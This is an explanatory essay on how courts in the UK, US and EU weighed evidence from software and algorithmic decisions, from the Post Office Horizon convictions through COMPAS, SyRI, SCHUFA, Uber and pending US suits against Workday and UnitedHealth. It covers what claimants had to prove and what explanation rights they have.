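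Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Solicitors Journal puts the figure at more than 700 from 2000 to 2015, which probably counts only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Defendants could challenge the presumption, but the evidence that could have rebutted it belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. The defendants faced the same circular problem that Cen and colleagues describe in AI cases, where people need internal records to justify requesting those records.

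The records came out in a civil suit, *Bates v. Post Office*, in which more than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued as a group and hired their own computer expert, Jason Coyne. The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's known-error log, in which Fujitsu's support staff described faults and how to deal with them. With the log and Fujitsu's records of individual incidents, Coyne could trace faults to the branches where they had occurred.

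The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust. Its expert, Robert Worden, relied partly on statistical estimates that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. Mr Justice Fraser rejected that analysis. In December 2019 he found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The parties had settled a few days earlier, but he issued the judgment anyway, so his findings count as a court decision.

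As Worden's estimates illustrate, a system can be right in the great majority of transactions and still be wrong in the one before the court. Errors may also be more common among the cases that reach court. The known-error log was more useful than an average because it described specific faults that Coyne could look for in individual branches.

The Court of Appeal relied on Fraser's findings when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament quashed many more through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on May 24, 2024.

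In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, including whether to lift it for only some kinds of digital evidence. BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption "increasingly unfit" in its response, according to Computer Weekly. The former lawyer Stephen Mason also made a submission, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025). He told Computer Weekly that he wanted experts to write a code of practice for judges and lawyers and update it regularly.

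Language models make the presumption harder to defend, because a model can work as designed and still give a false answer. Copilot showed no sign of a malfunction when it gave Schopf three different figures. An English court that presumed Copilot was operating correctly would have learned almost nothing about whether any of the figures was right.

Computer Weekly reported that Fraser himself saw no simple replacement for the current rules. The ministry's call for evidence on the presumption closed in April 2025. In September 2026, the ministry's page still listed the call only as closed, and there is no reported change to the presumption.

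## What did courts require of public bodies that decide by algorithm?

The subpostmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted had to overcome a presumption that the computer was working, but people who sue a public body over its algorithm can often rely on duties the body owes them. In the United States the main one is due process, which requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. American courts treat a disability benefit or a secure teaching job as property. In Europe, claimants can invoke the right to respect for private life.

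Between 2016 and 2020, courts in three countries ruled on five algorithmic systems that public bodies used. Challenges to four of them succeeded at least in part, and none of those challengers had to prove that the software had made an error about a particular person.

These cases involve two kinds of evidence, and a court may have plenty of one and none of the other. Evidence of general accuracy comes from validation and shows how often a system is right. Evidence about the individual result shows whether one person's score came from the right data and a correct calculation.

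| Case | System | General accuracy | Individual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W.* (Idaho, 2016) | Disability budgets | Faulty data, no regular testing | Formula open, assessment booklet barred from hearings |
| *Houston* (Texas, 2017) | Teacher scores | Disputed | No way to recompute a score |
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | Risk of reoffending | Mixed studies, none from Wisconsin | Answers visible, weights secret |
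| SyRI (Netherlands, 2020) | Benefit and tax fraud | Validation claimed but not shown | No duty to tell people about a report |
| *Bridges* (England and Wales, 2020) | Face recognition | No adequate check for bias | An officer reviewed each match |

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho pays for home care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, a US public health insurance program. Every year an assessor fills in a six-page form about each person's needs and enters the answers into a computer. The software starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one claimant, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments. The cost of her care had to stay within the total.

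Participants sued after the state's Department of Health and Welfare cut their budgets in 2011. Their complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), a civil liberties group, alleged that the department called its method "secrets" and had cut budgets by as much as 42 percent. An injunction required the department to let participants copy the documents behind their budgets, and the two sides later agreed that anyone could inspect the formula and its data. The court included that right in a *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016).

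The claimants and their experts could therefore study how the department had built the tool. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described their findings in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The department had started with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had an identification number that matched nothing in its systems. Others lacked payment totals or contained implausible figures, such as a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. It did not find out at the time why the software rejected the others.

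Winmill wrote that 66 percent of the original sample had gone unused. That is roughly right as a share of the records left after the first cull, but 79 percent of all 3,512 records went unused.

The department replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 can be large enough, but it is unrepresentative if the missing records differ from those that remain. The department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because of a change in record-keeping there. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control.

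A program manager estimated that the tool might give too little to about 15 percent of participants, or roughly 540 people. Snow put the figure at up to 10 percent, or roughly 360 people. The department countered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was adequate. The department's figure was even weaker evidence because care plans had to fit within the budget, so spending could hardly have exceeded it.

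A human review called reconsideration had led to increases in 62 percent of cases before the department abolished it. This shows that complaints were often justified, but it is not the tool's error rate, since people with a bad result were probably more likely to seek a review.

The department had never checked how many people received too little, and it had not updated the tool every year although it knew this was necessary. The program manager testified that the department had intended to run regular tests but stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit continued. As a result, the department had no test results to defend the tool.

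Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property, violating due process. Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, he did not prescribe a method. He ordered the department to draw up a plan with the claimants' lawyers for improving the tool and testing it regularly. He added that the court was not requiring perfection.

The ruling also covered what a person needs to contest a budget. Assessors scored each participant's skills and behavior in a 20-page booklet and copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, where an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost it money and let people prepare for the questions. Winmill found that participants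 could not prove a scoring error without the document that contained it. A protective order, which restricts who may see a document and what they may do with it, would deal with most of the publisher's concerns.

In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the department's notices were inadequate because they did not explain why a budget had fallen. Winmill later rejected a new draft because an assessor could tick a box stating that she had "observed or verified" a change without saying how. In his example of an adequate notice, the assessor wrote that she had seen the participant improve at expressing himself and getting dressed. Such a notice describes what changed about the person and how the assessor knows, but not the formula.

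Winmill thought that even a good explanation would not be enough for many participants. Almost 39 percent had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that none of her clients could handle an appeal alone. He therefore required the department to find someone competent who would commit to helping the participant before it confirmed a cut.

### The Houston teachers' scores

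The Houston school district bought its teacher scores from SAS, a private software company. SAS's program, EVAAS, compared the growth in test results of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference might vary by chance. The district used this score to sort teachers into five bands, with anyone below −2 in the lowest. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

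The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the Houston school district, which asked for summary judgment. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on that request in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

The teachers had asked for the algorithm and its source code. The district replied that it did not have them because SAS treated them as trade secrets and would not share them with its customer. The district admitted that it never audited the scores and that a teacher could not recompute one. The teachers' expert could not do so either, despite having far more access than any teacher.

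The district had told teachers that it would not correct individual mistakes, because correcting one meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

Smith distinguished two meanings of accuracy. In the narrow sense, a score is accurate if SAS followed its own method with the right data and properly tested software. The district lost on this point, and the due process claim survived. Smith relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not retest them, and the court overturned the dismissals. The Houston district argued that nobody needs to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. But a difference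 of a few hundredths could change a teacher's rating, since a score of −2.01 fell into the lowest band and −1.99 did not.

The teachers lost on the broader question of accuracy, whether the scores measured good teaching. One of their experts had conceded that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between the scores and a teacher's effect on test results. The constitutional test required only that the policy be rational, which in Smith's view left governments free to use "blunt tools".

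The Idaho claimants won on general accuracy, while the Houston teachers lost on that point but succeeded on their individual results. This is partly because the courts applied different legal tests. Winmill never asked whether a rational official could have adopted the Idaho tool, and the tool might have passed that test.

No Houston teacher had proved that a score was wrong. Their case was weakest on whether the scores determined who lost their jobs. The district said the scores were one factor among several, and in each of three school years only 20 to 25 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective left their jobs. But the district had cited the scores in letters recommending dismissal. Because the teachers wanted an injunction rather than damages, they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

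### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

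Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether his sentence rested on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument without dissent.

The court answered the objection about secrecy by noting that Loomis had seen everything the trial judge saw. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that the police had arrested him twelve times, and he could correct any wrong answers. He could also use other evidence to argue that the scores were mistaken. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a judge had based a death sentence partly on information the defense had never received.

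The evidence of COMPAS's general accuracy was mixed. New York had found its predictions satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found little evidence that COMPAS measured what it was supposed to measure. A 2010 study for the same department found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. ProPublica had analyzed about 10,000 defendants in a Florida county and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding. Nobody had validated the program on people in Wisconsin. The justices wrote that they were not in a position to judge the research.

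Even a reliable COMPAS score is weak evidence about one person, because it predicts how a group with similar characteristics will behave. The state's corrections department said, for example, that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision scores medium or high for risk of violence, even without ever having committed a violent offense.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions that Northpointe has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies raise concerns about race, that there is no Wisconsin validation study, and that the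 program was not developed for sentencing.

Evidence that the score had made no difference to the sentence decided the appeal. The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without it. That statement deserves some skepticism because it came after the challenge, especially as the judge had cited the scores when ruling out probation. The better evidence came from Loomis's own lawyer, who acknowledged that he would not be contesting the sentence if it had not referred to COMPAS.

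Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief. Secrecy about how COMPAS worked also left the role of gender unclear. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender improved accuracy but did not establish which account was correct.

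### Does a person need to see the calculation?

The Wisconsin and Texas courts both let the vendor keep its trade secrets, but they disagreed about how a public body may use a result produced by a secret method. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought a defendant needed a chance to respond to the score by correcting the inputs and offering other evidence, with written cautions to help the judge decide how much weight to give it. Judge Smith, in the Texas case, thought a teacher needed a chance to find the error. If the vendor's secrecy prevented that, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

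The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. Smith cited *Loomis* in a footnote as a case about a "non-determinative factor". Houston argued that its scores were non-determinative too, but Smith rejected this because the district's own policies told officials to remove teachers who scored badly. Loomis could also check his answers, whereas a Houston teacher's score depended on the test results of students across the state.

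The facts do not fully explain the difference between the two rulings. If Northpointe had made a coding mistake, Loomis would have been no better able to find it than a Houston teacher. A judge who reads the cautions learns that a score may be wrong but has no way of telling whether it is. On this point Smith's reasoning is stronger, at least where the score affects the outcome.

The Wisconsin court could reply that recomputing a score shows only that the software did what its maker intended. Validation, which compares scores with what people later did, is a better check on the formula and does not require the weights. Wisconsin could have commissioned a validation study before using COMPAS in its courts.

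The benefit of the secrecy is also doubtful. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A state could publish such a formula in full. The Idaho court's solution, confidential access for the people affected, lies between the two positions. It works only if the public body has the material to hand over, and Houston did not.

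### A fraud model that nobody could inspect

The Dutch government's SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) searched linked government files for signs of benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, pensions, education and benefits. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the files through a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign. The agency then sent the records of everyone who scored above a cut-off to government analysts, who decided whom to name in a risk report. A report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned.

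Civil society groups and two individuals sued the State, and a trade union federation joined them. They wanted the court to strike down the SyRI legislation and order the State to disclose the risk models used in two projects. According to The Hague District Court (2020), the State described its method only in outline. The State said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, not self-learning software, and that inspectors had validated the model. It kept the warning signs secret because people who knew them could adjust their behavior.

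The judges found that they could not assess the State's description of SyRI because the State had given them no information they could verify. They also could not see how the system had been validated. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, they accepted that SyRI was not using self-learning software at the time, but they noted that the law would have allowed it.

On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and had no binding effect, according to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the Convention requires a fair balance between that aim and people's private lives. It held that the State could not meet this requirement with a system that outsiders could not check. The court did not require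 proof that SyRI caught fraudsters, and it did not draw an adverse inference that the hidden model was inaccurate or biased.

The lack of verification was more serious because the system might have been biased. The State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Because the model used so much data, it might have linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and the court could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this.

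The State's worry about people gaming the system is a reasonable ground for keeping the indicators secret, since someone who knew a cut-off could stay just below it, but it is a poor reason for withholding validation results. The State could have disclosed how many of the people named in risk reports turned out to have broken the rules without revealing any indicators. It should have had these figures, because the legislation required agencies to report the outcome of each risk report to the minister.

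No claimant had to show that a report was wrong. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a report when they could not find out how the model worked. It left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

### Face recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vehicles and poles at public events and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The software, NeoFace Watch, turned each face into a set of numbers and calculated how similar it was to each face on the watchlist. If the similarity passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The police may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 50 deployments, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police*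 (2020).

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had captured him twice, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once at a defense exhibition. He did not complain of a false match. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in August 2020 on three of five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). The court found that the use of the technology was not "in accordance with law", that the police had not properly assessed its impact on data protection, and that they had breached the public sector equality duty (Tomlinson, 2020). That duty requires British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The court rejected his argument that the police had used the technology disproportionately, according to SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial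 recognition technology was proportionate* (2020).

The Law Gazette reports that, in its equality ruling, the court found the police had not done enough to make sure the technology was free of racial or gender bias. That finding concerns the police's failure to check, not whether the software was biased. Under the equality duty, a public body can break the law by failing to investigate a risk, even if the risk later proves unfounded.

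The police did have some figures on accuracy. In the shopping street, the software produced ten possible matches, of which two were wrong, an error rate of 20 percent. At the exhibition it produced one, which was correct. If the shopping street deployment scanned the average number of faces, about 10,000, the software wrongly flagged only 0.02 percent of them. Neither percentage shows whether the mistakes fell more heavily on women or on people from ethnic minorities.

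To find out whether the software produced more false alerts for one group than for another, the police would have had to know who was in the crowd as well as who triggered an alert. The system immediately deleted the faces of people it did not match, which protected their privacy but removed the simplest basis for a comparison. The police could have counted from the ordinary video, which they kept for 31 days, or tested the software on volunteers. The officer's check of each match protected individuals from the consequences of a false alert but could not show whether false alerts were more common for some groups.

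### After the rulings

Claimants who win because a system lacks testing do not necessarily get a decision on their own cases. In Idaho, 16 named claimants also argued that budget cuts put them at serious risk of having to move into institutions. Winmill refused to rule for either side on that claim. Proof that the tool was generally unreliable did not settle it, because the answer depended on each person's disability and the other services available.

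Smith's opinion in *Houston* was not a final judgment either. It let the teachers' due process claim proceed, and the district settled later that year, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The union side said in a statement on the settlement, published by the American Federation of Teachers, that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. The Dutch ruling, by contrast, is final because the government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

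Replacing a system takes longer than stopping one. The 2016 settlement in Idaho required a new budget system, but the state has still not put a fair one in place, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account from the claimants' side. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who works with the parties on the court's behalf, to speed up the process.

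## What must private companies disclose about their algorithms' decisions?

Private companies generally owe their customers no due process, so people turned down by a bank or an employer cannot use the argument that helped the Houston teachers. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask a company how it reached an automated decision about them, without suing first or showing that the decision was wrong. In the United States, people usually have to file a lawsuit and get it past a motion to dismiss to get that information.

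Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions that software alone makes about a person if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented to them. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about what that meant. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note, describes one influential reading, under which a company only had to explain in general terms how its system worked, not why it had reached a particular result.

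### When a credit score is the decision

A German woman, called OQ in court papers, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which facts it used and how much each one counted. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court referred the legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

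In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that only the lender made a decision. The court reasoned that SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give her one either because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

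The evidence that banks drew "strongly" on the credit score was a finding by the Wiesbaden court that a low score led them to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU accepted this finding without testing it, since its task was to interpret the law. Another agency could therefore argue that its customers treat its scores differently. A lender that approves a third of low scorers after reading their payslips, for example, is arguably not drawing strongly on the score. This argument will depend on approval figures that companies hold and applicants cannot see.

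The ruling did not establish that OQ's score was wrong, and SCHUFA said it had already erased the score. The ruling put SCHUFA's business at some legal risk, because automated scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, since the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### What counts as an explanation

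An Austrian woman, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain sociodemographic data about her equal weight, but it argued that this was enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It lost in court in October 2019 and then provided nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK had to sue again.

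The agency's information showed that CK had very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down for insufficient credit standing. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency should give CK the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

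The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making system worked and of the result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither "a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. The judges suggested that the Vienna court that referred the case might accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

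The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. A description of a method that gives her a good rating does not explain why she got a bad one. If the Vienna court confirms that the two ratings differed, the agency must explain the difference.

The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. CK could do little with the formula or the strangers' scores on the expert's list, but a court could use them to check whether the plain explanation she received was true. This depends on the authority examining the material closely, and the city council in CK's case had been satisfied with almost no information.

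The CJEU leaves the underlying dispute for the Vienna court to decide, according to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The CJEU's interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

### One refusal, three answers

Suppose Petra applies to a bank for a 6,000-euro loan to replace her kitchen. A credit agency estimates the probability that she will repay it, and the bank refuses anyone below 90 percent. The agency starts from a fixed number and adds or subtracts an amount for each of four facts:

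| Fact | Petra's data | Weight | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | | | +2.70 |
| Years at current address | 1 | +0.10 per year | +0.10 |
| Age of oldest bank account | 8 years | +0.05 per year | +0.40 |
| Late payments in the last two years | 1 | −0.80 each | −0.80 |
| Share of credit card limit in use | 60% | −1.50 at 100% | −0.90 |
| **Total** | | | **1.50** |

The agency converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Petra's total of 1.50 gives 81.8 percent, so the bank refuses the loan. She would have needed a total of about 2.20.

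Petra asks why. The agency could reply with its formula: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = 2.7 + 0.10*A* + 0.05*B* − 0.80*L* − 1.50*U*. The formula is complete and accurate, and a statistician with her data could use it to check the score. But Petra does not know what the letters stand for, which values the agency entered or what cutoff the bank used.

The bank could instead reply that it considered the applicant's address history, the age of her accounts, her payment record and her use of credit. She can understand this answer, but it is equally true of every applicant the bank accepted. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was roughly this kind of answer.

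A third reply would be: "Your estimated probability of repayment was 81.8 percent, and the bank requires 90. Our records show one late payment, on an electricity bill in March. Without it, the figure would have been 90.9 percent. You would also have reached 90 percent if you had owed 260 euros on your credit card instead of 1,200." If Petra paid that bill on time, she knows which record to correct and can ask the bank to reconsider. If she paid late, she knows that reducing her card debt would help. The CJEU suggested this kind of reply, which specialists call a counterfactual explanation.

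An explanation like Petra's has two weaknesses. The agency chooses which change to mention, so it could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for eight years. That answer meets the same description but is useless to her. The explanation also shows only how the formula produced her result. It contains no evidence on the validation question of whether one late electricity bill really predicts that someone will default on a loan.

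Answers like the third one can also reveal a trade secret, at least when the formula is simple. Anyone can calculate the total from an exact probability, because *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each applicant who knows their own data and exact probability therefore has one equation with five unknowns, the starting number and the four weights. Five applicants with sufficiently different data could pool their answers and solve for the whole formula. The agency could make this much harder by rounding the probabilities or by stating only whether a change would have reversed the refusal, and Petra would lose almost nothing. So the worry about secrecy justifies some care in how the agency answers, but not a refusal to answer.

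### Did anyone at Uber review the decisions?

The European right to an explanation applies mainly to decisions made by software alone, so a company can avoid it by showing that a person made the decision. Uber tried this when drivers asked why it had shut down their accounts for alleged fraud.

The first court to hear the case accepted Uber's account of human review because the drivers had not contested it, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021). The court therefore found that no decision was fully automated and denied the drivers an explanation. In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the blog reported, a court for the first time ordered a company to explain a fully automated decision.

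The drivers appealed, with the support of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments, two on Uber and one on Ola. The drivers wanted information about the closed accounts and about how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of their requests.

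Four drivers sued Uber over the closure of their accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber said that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said its internal protocols then required two members of its operational risk team to examine other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud.

The judges did not believe that Uber's employees had meaningfully reviewed the decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary by a labor-market information service, adds that the court had no examples or figures showing that the risk team in Kraków had spoken to drivers after a first warning and then decided whether to close their accounts. The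 court concluded that the review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

The fourth driver lost. It was undisputed that Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and the judges found it plausible that a person had really been involved, so the driver had no right to an explanation of an automated decision. An interview is fairly good evidence of human involvement, but it proves only that someone heard the driver's side. Records of how often the risk team had overruled the software would have shown whether its members were free to disagree with it, but Uber produced none for any of the four drivers.

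Uber gave both courts essentially the same description of its procedure. That was enough in 2021 because the drivers did not challenge it. In 2023 they did, and the description was no longer enough because Uber could not support it with individual cases. After the ruling, Uber still said that its decisions had rested on human review, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

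Uber also argued that an explanation would help fraudsters get around its checks and benefit competitors. The court held that this did not justify withholding everything, because Uber could give a partial account. According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Under this standard, Petra would learn that late payments and card debt count heavily. That is better than a bare list of factors, but she would still not know whether the electricity bill was decisive.

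On October 5, 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber's next explanations still did not comply with the appeal ruling for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, but that the company had sufficiently explained its decision to a third. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) put the penalty at nearly 600,000 euros, payable to the drivers.

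In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about 825 million euros over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case grew out of a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the CNIL. Here too the parties disagree about human review. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had permanently closed some accounts because of low customer ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent closures and that the fine was disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said it would appeal, and no court has reviewed the evidence behind the fine.

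Metikoš objects that the Amsterdam judges read the right too narrowly, because people may need an explanation just as much when an employee makes the final decision but relies heavily on an algorithm. The SCHUFA ruling, eight months later, met part of this objection. Under that ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even if a bank employee signs every refusal. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the CJEU was worried that neither would have to explain the score. It did not have to decide what happens when one company both calculates a score and reviews it.

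The EU's AI Act may cover more of these cases. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to *Déjà vu?*, a journal article comparing it with the GDPR. A system can have a role even when a person makes the final decision. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, warn that the new right leaves many legal questions unanswered, as the GDPR's did.

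### Two American lawsuits

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Like SCHUFA, Workday says that its customers make the decisions. It also denies that its software discriminates.

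In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of Mobley's suit against Workday go forward. She found it plausible that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. He also alleged that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing makes it likely that no person read that application, but an AI system didn't necessarily score it either, because an employer can automatically reject everyone who answers no to a simple question, such as whether they have a particular license.

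In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on a preliminary basis as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had warned that the group could be enormous, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. That July she ruled that the group included applicants screened with HiredScore, an AI tool that Workday had acquired in 2024, although the company had argued that it was a separate product. She also ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on HiredScore's features. The list helps to show whose applications the tool processed, but it contains no evidence of how the tool ranked them.

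The other lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in Minnesota in November 2023. The families of two patients who had died alleged that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. The program estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

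The complaint alleges that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Even if both figures are correct, they do not give the program's error rate, just as the share of successful reviews did not in Idaho. Reversals would have exposed fewer than 2 wrong denials in every 1,000, and almost none of the others would have been checked.

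In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents told members that medical staff would make coverage decisions, and a court can compare that promise with what the company did without judging whether any patient needed more care. Like the Uber drivers, the families may therefore be able to win without proving that the program was inaccurate, if they prove that nobody with medical training really made the decision. Later in 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to divide discovery into stages, beginning with a narrow set of issues.

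As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether nH Predict wrongly ended anyone's care.

### A right to ask or a right to sue

The main advantage of the European right is that the person affected can use it without a lawyer, a financial loss or a theory of what went wrong. Mobley had to describe discrimination plausibly before he could see any of Workday's records, which is the circular problem that Cen and colleagues found in other AI cases. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific reasons on request, so an American Petra could at least learn about the late payment. Rejected job applicants there have no comparable general right.

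The European route has been slow when a company resists. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won in 2019, but more than five years later judges were still working out what she should receive. The Uber drivers needed an appeal and then a penalty. In the United States, Mobley's suit survived a motion to dismiss after about 17 months and the Lokken suit after 15. A European dealing with a cooperative company, though, may get an answer within weeks.

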